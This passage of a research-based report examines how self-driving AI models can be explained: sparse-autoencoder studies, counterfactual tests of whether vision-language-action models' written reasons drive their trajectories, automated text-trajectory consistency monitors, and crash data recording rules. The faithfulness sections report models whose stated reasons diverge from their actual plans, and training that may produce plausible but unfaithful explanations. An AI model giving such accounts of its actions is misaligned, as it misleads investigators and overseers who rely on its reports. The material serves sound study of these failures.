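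Motzkus and Bernhard similarly criticize the maps for showing where the network focuses but not what it has learned to represent. When several things influence a decision, a map tends to show only the most prominent one. Their own maps, which used a more elaborate method to trace individual features back to the image, could also mislead. Some features may respond to lighting or weather, which have no particular location, or to everything except a certain object. In one of the models, the structure of the image network also tended to produce high values in the middle of the picture, which could mask the real signal.

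A map of the image also leaves out every input that isn't an image. For example, a map for Alpamayo 1.5 could highlight a stopped car even though the plan depended mostly on the model's motion data.

### Sparse autoencoders

A driving model may have outputs for detected objects or written reasoning, but these do not identify the internal features that its planner uses, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) points out. It tries to find such features with a sparse autoencoder, and so do Motzkus and Bernhard. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that separates the mixed signals inside a larger one. If $x$ is the list of activations at some point in the driving model, the autoencoder has an encoder $E$, which turns $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and a dictionary $D$, which turns $z$ back into activations. Training makes the reconstruction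 as accurate as possible:

$$\min_{E,D}\ \lVert x - D z\rVert^2, \qquad z = E(x), \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero entries in } z.$$

The limit $k$ makes $z$ sparse, so the autoencoder can use only a few features for each scene. It therefore does best if each feature stands for something that tends to occur as a unit. Ideally, cyclists, wet roads and left turns each get their own feature.

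Motzkus and Bernhard applied this to two end-to-end trajectory-scoring models, GTRS and iPAD. They placed the autoencoder just before the scoring step, where the model has already combined all its information about a candidate trajectory. The version they chose for GTRS has 256 features, of which 64 can be active at once. They interpreted features by looking at the scenes in which each was most active. For example, one responded to yellow road markings at left turns, and several responded to a car ahead, depending on its distance, type and colour. They acknowledge that many features have no clear meaning.

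The autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the activations. But running GTRS on the reconstructed activations lowered its driving score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the missing 0.5% evidently included something the model used.

GTRS gives each trajectory separate scores for aspects such as compliance with traffic lights. To see which features affected which score, Motzkus and Bernhard set one feature at a time to its average value and recorded how much each score changed. The "car ahead" features affected all the scores. One of them, feature 58, influenced the traffic-light score, although a car in front does not determine whether the light is red. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the training data, in which a car close in front often appears at a junction or in a queue at a light.

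This looks like the kind of shortcut that imitation learning produces, and nobody could have identified it from the trajectory. It is less clear whether the shortcut does any harm. The model's measured compliance with traffic lights was 0.9987 out of 1, but that average is weak evidence that the model stops at red lights if most scenes contain none. Someone could test for the shortcut by erasing the car ahead from scenes with a red light and checking whether the model still planned to stop. Motzkus and Bernhard do not report such a test.

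Their finding about iPAD is simpler and more convincing. When they removed the image from its rear camera, the features did not change, and they could not measure any influence of that camera on the model's output. The model evidently learned to plan without the rear camera, presumably because the training data rarely rewarded using it. They suspect the same may be true of other models trained on this data. If a car running such a model pulled out in front of a motorcycle coming up behind, engineers would already know that the rear image had played no part in the decision.

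### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it by permanently setting features 59, 71 and 177 to zero. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it.

| Measure (higher is better) | Autoencoder only | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
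| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

Deleting three numbers raised the overall score by 0.096, but part of that gain only offsets the damage done by inserting the autoencoder. Compared with the untouched model, which scored 0.524, the gain is 0.069. That is still a large improvement for such a small change, if the result is reliable.

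Motzkus and Bernhard may have chosen the features and scored the altered model on the same scenes. They scored it on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, and do not report using a separate set of scenes to choose the features. Some of the 256 features will look harmful on any given set by chance, and removing those will raise the score on that set without necessarily helping elsewhere. They could have checked for this by choosing features on half of the scenes and scoring the altered model on the other half. They also do not report removing random groups of three features, which would have shown how unusual the result is.

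Their tests of other autoencoders give some idea of how much the score varies when no features are removed. A larger autoencoder with 1,024 features scored 0.552. That is 0.028 above the untouched model, or about two fifths of the gain from removing the three features, and it required no understanding of the features. Another scored only 0.418. The altered model's 0.593 is still better than all of them, so removing the features probably had some effect.

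A bigger doubt is that the model may just have become more cautious. Its progress fell by about a sixth, and a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit something or leave the road. NAVSIM's scoring favours caution, because a plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero, while a slow plan loses only part of its score. The other vehicles in NAVSIM also follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so a slow car never makes the vehicles behind it brake.

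Motzkus and Bernhard agree that the altered model is more conservative. They also show examples in which it stays in its lane where the original model took a riskier path to get further. Its better score for driving direction is consistent with those examples, and slowing down alone wouldn't obviously produce it. To separate the two effects, one could penalise fast trajectories in the original model until its progress also fell to 0.54, then compare the scores. Without that comparison, it seems likely that caution accounts for a good part of the gain.

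Motzkus and Bernhard also do not say what any of the three features represents. They found a setting that makes GTRS drive differently, which could be useful, but did not explain why the original drove badly.

### Explaining one crash

The influence of a feature in this kind of study is an average. If $f(z_n)$ is a score in scene $n$, and $z_n^{(i)}$ is the same list of features with feature $i$ set to its usual value, the influence of the feature over $N$ scenes is

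$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|f(z_n) - f\!\left(z_n^{(i)}\right)\right|.$$

Suppose a feature changes the score by 0.01 in 999 scenes and by 0.5 in one, where the car crashed. Its average influence is about 0.0105, so it would rank below a feature that always changes the score by 0.02, even though it may have determined the plan in the crash. Conversely, a feature with a large average influence may have been irrelevant to that crash.

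The average also depends on which trajectories go into it. Motzkus and Bernhard first examined the trajectories that GTRS had rated best, which avoided the car ahead. When they examined trajectories that would probably have hit it, the "car ahead" features had much more influence on the collision scores. An analysis of only a model's good decisions can therefore miss features that matter in its bad ones.

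The method also works on individual scenes. In one, the car was about to drive straight on where it could also have turned left. The feature for markings at left turns was strongly active, but it counted against the chosen trajectory. An engineer can therefore check separately what the network detected and how that affected its choice of trajectory. The object list of a modular system doesn't show that effect.

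To explain a crash in this way, engineers would need the exact network and its exact inputs from the seconds before the crash. They would look for features that were active at the time, change one, and check whether the network then chose a different trajectory. They would then have to simulate whether the new trajectory avoided the crash, and the result would be uncertain because the scene had been reconstructed.

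Inserting the autoencoder alters how the model drives, so the original mistake may disappear before anyone changes a feature, especially if two trajectories were nearly tied. Engineers would first have to confirm that the model still makes the mistake with the autoencoder in place.

If all of this succeeded, the engineers would know how the network arrived at its plan, but not why training had produced a network that plans this way. They might suspect, for instance, that the training data contained too few stopped cars. To test that, they would have to train several copies of the network, some with more stopped cars in the data and some without. Training a model of several billion parameters is expensive, so few companies are likely to do this over a single crash.

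## When a driving model gives its reasons in words, are they the real ones?

An explanation seems much easier to get from a vision-language-action model than from analyzing a network with sparse autoencoders, because the model writes one down before the car moves. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian just after its model wrote "a pedestrian is crossing, so I will stop". An engineer could apparently rule out a detection failure and look at how the model turned its decision into a trajectory. *ORION* (2025), which introduced a model of the same name, reports that the model's trajectory follows its written reasoning, and presents this as a sign of "surprising interpretability".

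A driving model's stated reasons can be the real ones only if the trajectory depends on what the text means and the text depends on what is in view. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the action.

### Changing the words

One way to test the first condition is to change only the text. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo this way, on 799 scenes from one collection of recorded drives and 349 from another. They let each model write its reasoning, altered the text, fed it back and had the model produce a new trajectory from the same camera images.

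Three of the alterations changed the stated decision. A language model rewrote it (turning "nudge left" into "nudge right", for instance), a template negated it, or a decision from another scene replaced it. In two further tests, the researchers deleted the text or put meaningless filler in its place. Since any new wording can shift a trajectory slightly, they also fed back a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

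$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a)$$

Here $a$ is the trajectory from the original text, $a_T$ is the one from the altered text, and $D$ is the average distance between their waypoints. For comparison, the researchers blanked the cameras, which moved the trajectories by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average, depending on the model. The table gives each effect as a percentage of that movement.

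| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first collection | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, second collection | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION, first collection | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo R1, second collection | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, second collection | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

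Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Changing the decision in ORION's text moved its trajectory no further than a paraphrase did. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of decision, but its largest response was just 19.46% of its response to blanking the cameras.

That figure doesn't mean the text accounts for a fifth of the decision. Blanking the cameras removes the road, the lanes and all the traffic, while a model that perfectly followed an instruction to pass a lorry on the other side might move its path by only a metre or two. It would be more informative to know how far such a model would have moved in each scene. By that standard, the text's influence still looks weak where the decision was whether to stop. After 6.4 seconds, the duration of Alpamayo's plans, a car that stops from 40 km/h is nearly 60 metres further back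 than one that carries on. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by an average of only 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, though this average also includes small sideways moves.

### Strong or weak?

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *VLADriveBench*, that Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly influences its driving. On an empty street in the CARLA simulator, they replaced the model's text. Text about a pedestrian shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, and text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres. Text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When they inserted the text about a car throughout a closed-loop run, the model had driven 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds.

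The two groups disagree more about how to describe the results than about the results themselves. Shifts of a few tens of centimetres are large compared with the model's ordinary variation in Nguyen and colleagues' runs, but small compared with the effect of blanking its cameras. Both groups find that the meaning of the text matters most in Alpamayo 1.5, less in Alpamayo R1 and hardly at all in ORION. The 20 metres come from repeating one message at every step, whereas a model driving normally writes new text for each plan and can correct itself.

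ORION's results show that text can affect a trajectory through something other than its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout another run. It shortened the planned distance in 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order did so in 81.4% of steps, by 0.429 metres. A string that only repeated the word "depicts" did so in 90.4% of steps, by 0.846 metres.

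Yet ORION's text usually matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did. Within 10 metres of a crossing pedestrian, the stated and planned changes of speed agreed 92% of the time for ORION and 47% for Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo tended to slow early, so its text still described slowing down when it had almost stopped. ORION's text and trajectory presumably agreed because both responded to the same images, so anyone judging the models by agreement alone would have trusted the wrong one.

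How much Alpamayo 1.5's text influences its driving also depends on how obvious the hazard is. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on the road while inserting a statement that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for a car blocking the lane. With its own text, it stopped for every obstacle. However, the same model drove into stopped vehicles in most of Cercola and colleagues' closed-loop runs, so how reliably it stops depends heavily on the set-up. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real images, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that CARLA's artificial images probably make it rely more on text than it would on a real street.

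These runs also show that faithful reasoning can be dangerous. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four attempts while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When text about accelerating was inserted, it finished the route every time. The original text was wrong about the road, but it apparently gave the real reason the car had stopped. ORION would be less vulnerable to such a mistake, but its text is also much less useful for explaining its mistakes.

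### One green light

Chembu and colleagues went further than Manalu's group and described the reasoning as ornamental. In *CausalDriveBench*, they tested this in one scene, where the car was accelerating straight through a green light. They replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with each of five texts, including ones about a sudden red light, a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, and turns to the left and right. None of them measurably changed the model's trajectory.

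The scene may be part of the explanation. A green light at an open junction leaves little doubt about what to do, and Nguyen and colleagues found that text has less influence when the image is clear. Chembu and colleagues also measured the effect coarsely, by whether the plotted trajectories fanned out, and such a plot could easily hide a shift of half a metre.

Neither point explains why the text still had no effect after they masked both the camera images and the car's past motion, which left the text as the only description of the scene. The inserted text may never have reached the part of Alpamayo that generates the trajectory. In the other two studies, the text must have affected trajectory generation, because texts with different meanings produced different trajectories. Given this doubt about the single Alpamayo scene, it shouldn't outweigh hundreds of scenes with a measurable effect.

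The wider results of *CausalDriveBench* are easier to reconcile with the others. When the prompt described a change to the scene, such as the light turning red, ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, and Alpamayo 1.5's did in 34.0%. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a model answered causal questions and how well it predicted the human driver's path (r = −0.1). But comparing models can't show whether the text affects the trajectory within any one of them.

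### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's unaltered text matched its own trajectory. For scenes where the text described a planned move to the left or right, they looked at which side the trajectory ended on. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes in the first collection. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance, and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121.

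This is a poor test of a small "nudge", because the road may bend. On a curve of radius $R$, a car that simply follows its lane for a distance $d$ moves sideways, relative to its original heading, by about

$$y \approx \frac{d^2}{2R}.$$

At 40 km/h, a car covers 71 metres in 6.4 seconds. Even a gentle curve with a radius of 500 metres would carry it 5 metres to one side, several times further than a typical nudge. The car may also have returned to the middle of its lane by then.

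Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, give an example from Alpamayo 1.5. The model wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the lane bent to the right, so the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right, and the endpoint test would count this as a contradiction.

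If most of Alpamayo's announced moves were nudges, bends in the road could by themselves push its score towards 50%. They would also scatter the endpoints so widely that a real difference of a metre between "left" and "right" might not show up in 155 scenes. The test is fair for full turns, but Manalu and colleagues do not separate these from nudges. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" trajectories typically ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of them were turns. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so its text and trajectory could agree because both follow the instruction. Changing its text had only a small effect, which is consistent with this explanation.

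Yu and colleagues' own estimate of about a quarter is more believable than the half implied by the endpoint test, because people compared the text with the trajectory using video of the scene. Among 100 Alpamayo 1.5 plans with sound text, they judged that 26 did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the rate in ordinary driving may be quite different.

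### Does the text match the scene?

For the second condition, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. None of the new texts still treated the missing object as present.

That is good evidence that the text responds to the image, but the trajectory did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the object erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, yet the trajectory barely changed.

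Text that depends on the image can still be wrong about it. Yu and colleagues rejected 50 of 150 texts as unreliable. Of the rejected texts, 43 mentioned something that the images did not support, such as a vehicle directly ahead that was actually in the next lane. They judged 61 of the 75 texts about keeping to a lane reliable, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. One person did most of the labelling, though a second agreed in nine of the ten cases that both labelled.

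### Useful without being true

Developers can reply that written reasoning doesn't have to be faithful to be useful. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, or faithful without being functional.

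Foutter and colleagues compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often brought the trajectory closer to the human driver's even when the text had not changed or had become worse. The samples were spread thinly across many categories, and Foutter and colleagues call the link between better reasoning and better trajectories inconclusive. Still, the model's driving evidently improved in ways that its text did not reflect.

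In their survey, Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as a training aid. Some models learn from written explanations and then drive without writing any. One, OneVL, replaces the text with a few internal values. It scored 88.84 on a planning benchmark and took 4.46 seconds, compared with 88.29 and 6.58 seconds with written reasoning. This result is a good argument for training models on explanations, but it gives an investigator no reason to believe any particular explanation.

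Foutter and colleagues also want the text to be faithful, partly because they expect this to help in rare situations. They trained a planner to write a description of the scene, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre before giving its trajectory. A second model, Pinocchio, checked five links in this chain, such as whether the description matched the image and whether the trajectory carried out the justification. They rewarded the planner for consistent links as well as for an accurate trajectory.

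On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, the share of consistent outputs rose from 27.7% before reinforcement learning to 61.4% after it. Rewarding only accurate trajectories raised it to 43.4%. The larger gain came with a slightly larger average error, 4.32 metres instead of 4.17. Google's Gemini model did the final judging and had also supplied the labels for training Pinocchio, so part of the gain may reflect how Gemini tends to judge. In a check on 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

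The researchers also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. Their planner gave an appropriate reason and a matching trajectory in about five of these scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. The 1.6-fold improvement they report is therefore a difference of about two scenes.

A more basic problem is that a model's text can be consistent without being faithful. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model's text must be consistent, but acknowledge that a model can also write a consistent account and compute its trajectory without using it. The reward doesn't distinguish between a model that adapted its driving to its reasons and one that learned to write reasons that suit its driving. In the second case, training would make the text more convincing to an investigator without making it more informative.

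### Checking the text against the trajectory

A car could compare text and trajectory while it drives and treat a mismatch as a warning. How well this can work depends on how much the text reveals about the plan. In *SAY THE SAME, ACT DIFFERENTLY*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read only Alpamayo's text for 1,181 clips and predict whether the planned trajectory would come to a stop. It was right for 84.3% of the clips, but always predicting "no stop" would have been right for 75.5%, because only 24.5% of the plans stopped.

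Alpamayo used only 258 different texts for these clips, and 36.9% of the clips had a text that also appeared with the opposite outcome. The most common text, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle since it is directly ahead in our lane", accompanied 245 plans, which covered from 10 to 208 metres. Feng and colleagues also found that altered images can make a plan unsafe while the text stays the same word for word.

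Yu and colleagues tested automatic checks for whether a plan's text matches its planned path. They used the 100 plans with sound text, of which 74 were consistent and 26 were inconsistent. The simplest check looked for fixed phrases and matched them with types of movement. The others had an AI model compare the text with the planned path, using either the raw coordinates alone or the coordinates plus the car's position relative to its lane.

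| Check | Inconsistent plans caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Raw path, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | not measured |
| Lane position, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| Lane position, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane position, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Lane position, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

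Adding the lane position helped every judge, mainly because bends in the road no longer looked like changes of direction. But Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second, and of the judges Yu and colleagues timed, only Jev could roughly keep up. It raised false alarms on 22 of the 74 consistent plans. Even four false alarms in 74 would mean about one every two seconds if the car checked every plan and the errors were independent. With Qwen, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of inconsistent plans caught from 88% to 60%.

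Mismatches between plan and text are related to danger. Nine of the 100 plans were unsafe, and seven of those were inconsistent with their text. When given the lane position, every judge caught all seven, but also raised 18 to 38 false alarms among the 91 safe plans. The other two unsafe plans matched their text, so even a perfect consistency check would miss them. The tests also started with texts that people had already approved, and nobody can do that approval in a moving car.

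### After a crash

A model's text has one advantage over a driver's statement as evidence, because the model generated it before the crash, without hindsight. If the text mentions a pedestrian, the model had probably detected something it treated as one, because when Manalu and colleagues erased objects, the text stopped mentioning them. This inference is safer for some models than others. In Nguyen and colleagues' scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, Alpamayo 1.5's text mentioned nonexistent things in 17% to 19% of cases, and ORION's did so in 50% to 72%.

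An explanation that leaves out a pedestrian is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the model failed to detect her. One sentence has little room for everything the model has detected. When a pedestrian was 10 to 20 metres away, Alpamayo 1.5's explanations mentioned one about 76% of the time and ORION's only 25%.

In an explanation such as "I am slowing because of the pedestrian", the claim about cause is the least trustworthy part. The experiments give almost no reason to accept such claims from ORION. Those from Alpamayo 1.5 may be partly true, but an average over hundreds of scenes can't show what caused the model's action in any one of them.

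A mismatch between text and trajectory is still a useful clue. For one of Foutter and colleagues' altered images, Alpamayo 1.5 generated text saying it would yield to a cyclist, but its trajectory involved steering and no slowing down. An engineer would have good reason to examine how the model produced the trajectory before blaming its detection of the cyclist.

The engineer could also test the stated reason for that particular plan by rerunning the model three times with the original random numbers. The first two runs would keep the original images but replace the model's text, once with a paraphrase and once with the opposite decision. The third would erase the cyclist from the images and let the model write new text. If the paraphrase doesn't change the trajectory but the opposite decision does, the text probably influenced the plan. If erasing the cyclist changes the trajectory but neither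 change to the text does, the cyclist influenced the plan and the text didn't.

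## What does a car record about a crash, and what is missing?

To test whether a driving model's stated reason produced its plan, an engineer needs the exact images, software version and random numbers from the moment the model made the plan. After a crash, people outside the company may have none of these, and the car may have saved only a few seconds of speed and brake readings.

### The layers of evidence

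Published rules govern event data recorders and automated-driving status records. For most of the other records in the table, the company decides what to keep and for how long.

| Record | What it holds | Period and rate | What triggers saving | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder (US rule) | Speed, accelerator, brake on or off, seat belt, airbags | Last 5 s, twice a second | An abrupt enough change of speed, or an airbag firing | The owner, and others under legal exceptions |
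| Automated-driving status record (UN rules) | Times when automation switched on, off or into fallback, plus vehicle and sensor data around a collision | Single time stamps, with a continuous series around a trigger | Each change of status, and collisions | Anyone with lawful access, through a standard interface |
| Camera clips | Images from one or more cameras | 7 s before to 7 s after a trigger in the UN proposal, otherwise up to the maker | A collision, or a driver pressing "save" | The owner of a dashcam, otherwise the company |
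| Full sensor log | Camera, radar and lidar data | Up to the company | Up to the company | The company |
| Internal model outputs | Detected objects, forecasts, trajectories, written reasoning | Up to the company, at most once per plan | Up to the company | The company |
| Software and model version | The code and the network's parameters | As long as the company archives them | Each update | The company |
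| Remote-assistance messages | The car's questions, what staff saw, their replies | Up to the company | Each session | The company |

An event data recorder continuously overwrites a short buffer of measurements and copies it to permanent memory only after a crash that meets its threshold. The device suits a car with a human driver because speed and pedal positions reveal a good deal about what the driver did. When nobody is driving, the automated system's own data may be the only account of a collision, according to SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021). That standard adds data elements for automated driving to those that an ordinary recorder stores.

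The UN calls the status record the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, compares it to an aircraft's black box. The DSSAD would log, for instance, braking and signalling that the driving system initiated, and whether the driving system followed the correct procedure when it had to fall back to a minimal risk condition.

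The internal outputs explained most of what happened in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes. Uber's log contained the changing labels for the woman with the bicycle, and Cruise's contained the false "side collision" label. An event data recorder would not have stored either. The software version matters because the same images can lead to a different plan after an update. Cruise blacked out the version, among other details. Without the remote-assistance messages, an investigator could mistake a person's bad instruction for a bad decision by the software.

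### What the law requires

United States law requires cars to record little about a crash. Carmakers do not have to fit event data recorders, although the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety says over 99% of vehicles have one. That figure appears in *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the vehicle safety regulator. Cars with a recorder must store data from the five seconds before a crash, at two samples a second. The rule covers steering, anti-lock braking and stability control only in cars that record them anyway.

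NHTSA's research found that a five-second recording often misses the decisive manoeuvre at junctions and when a car runs off the road. In December 2024, NHTSA raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, starting with cars built in September 2027. Manufacturers objected, and in May 2026 NHTSA gave them more time. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031.

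Even the new version leaves out whether software was driving. A group from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes technical standards, asked NHTSA to adopt its standard for a status record. NHTSA declined because the request was outside the scope of its proposal, and said it would keep treating the two kinds of recorder separately.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) covers event data recorders and applies in countries that adopt it. The data it covers don't include the car's identification number, its location, the driver's identity, or the date and time. It also doesn't require manufacturers to add sensors just to fill in an entry.

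The new UN Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, requires vehicles to carry a data storage system whose safety-relevant records are available for oversight (UN News, 2026). It isn't binding yet. The United Nations received the draft on 28 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), and it will count as adopted in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless governments object within six months of the official notice.

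GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describes an April 2026 correction that makes camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. According to the same page, the final text in June changed the recording specifications again. Data must be retrievable through a publicly documented interface, whether the manufacturer stores them in the car or elsewhere, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The car's display must also show when the automation switched on and off.

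Unlike the United States, the European Union requires new cars to have an event data recorder. For automated cars that still have a driver, the European Union relies on UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, which already requires a status record.

None of these rules clearly requires a company to keep what its model computed while making a decision. The UN comes closest, because its working group on recorders approved definitions for "detected objects" in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Recorders may therefore have to keep some of the perception software's output. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists changes of status, vehicle dynamics and sensor information, but no forecasts, rejected trajectories or internal activations. An investigator could therefore learn that the software had detected a pedestrian but not where it predicted she would go, and that forecast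 was most of the explanation for the Tempe crash.

### Vallejo, October 2026

At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was walking across Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California. The 26-year-old at the wheel told the California Highway Patrol (CHP) that Full Self-Driving was on, and gave officers his dashcam video. The Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* gives the CHP's preliminary account, which is that the man walked onto the freeway from the right shoulder and stepped in front of the car, which was going about 70 mph. The video shows the car braking and veering left before its right front hit him. At least one other vehicle apparently ran over him afterwards and did not stop.

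The driver, Full Self-Driving, or a separate automatic emergency braking function could have braked, and the video doesn't show which. Who steered is a separate question, since the software might have braked and the driver turned the wheel a moment later. The driver's statement doesn't help much either, because few people could reconstruct the order of events afterwards. Pressing the brake normally switches Full Self-Driving off, so it could have been on until half a second before the impact and off at the impact.

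To tell whether the driver or the software acted first, an investigator would need synchronized records of whether Full Self-Driving was engaged, whether the driver pressed the brake pedal, how hard the driver turned the wheel, and what braking and steering the software commanded. These records would show, for example, whether Full Self-Driving commanded braking while the pedal was untouched, or switched off after the driver pressed it.

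The event data recorder would be a poor substitute. It may not even have saved anything, because a pedestrian barely slows a car. If a car of mass $M$ hits a person of mass $m$ at speed $v$ and carries them along, its speed falls by

$$\Delta v \approx \frac{m}{M+m}\,v = \frac{75}{1900+75}\times 113 \approx 4.3\ \text{km/h},$$

assuming a 1,900 kg car and a 75 kg man. The US threshold for saving is a change of 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, unless an airbag fires. The car had also braked, so the real change was probably smaller.

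If the recorder did save the event, its brake entry would at least be relevant, since the US definition refers to the pedal. This holds only if the car's software can brake without moving the pedal. But at two samples a second, a car travelling at 70 mph covers 15.6 metres between readings. Under NHTSA's timing tolerance, a reading labelled one second before the crash may come from any time between 1.1 seconds before it and the crash itself. At 70 mph, the car travels about 34 metres in that time. Sampling ten times a second doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the tolerance stays the same.

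Tesla may hold much better data, but the early reports do not mention any, and the CHP was still investigating. CBS News' *Pedestrian killed in overnight crash on I-80 in Vallejo* gives the same account as the Los Angeles Times and also attributes the claim about Full Self-Driving to the driver. The public evidence supports the claim that the car braked and swerved, but does not establish whether the software did this or the driver had to intervene. Counting the crash for or against Full Self-Driving would therefore require guessing which of these happened.

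The UN's status record wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because it is for automated driving systems and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2 driver assistance. Britain proposed in May 2026 to add the status of such assistance to the event data recorder, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This looks like the right place for it, because confusion about who is driving is most likely in cars where both the driver and the software can act.

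### Benavides v. Tesla

Recorded data are useful only if investigators can get them. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These details come from *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report by 凤凰网 that relays the American site Electrek.

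Her family and Angulo sued, and sought the data the car had saved around the collision. Tesla said it did not have the data. The plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who recovered it from a chip in the car's computer, The Washington Post reported in August 2025. Tesla later acknowledged in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer told the jury that the company had not thought it had the data, and denied any intent to hide it.

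According to Electrek's reporting on the trial, the car sent the bundle to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. The recovered data showed that Autopilot was steering as the car approached the end of the road, and that it didn't warn the driver to take over. Tesla stressed that the data also showed McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. An event data recorder logs use of the accelerator but not whether Autopilot gave a warning, so its record alone would have favoured Tesla's account.

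In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against it. Tesla appealed, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cancel the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs told the appeal court in September 2026 that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot. On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was again urging the court to throw out the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness.

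The dispute over the data shows that a plaintiff can depend on a company's ability, or willingness, to find a file. An automatic copy for the owner would have changed that, as would a rule against deleting the car's copy until someone had retrieved it, but a higher sampling rate or a longer buffer would not have. The dispute doesn't show that Autopilot caused the crash.

### What a complete log leaves open

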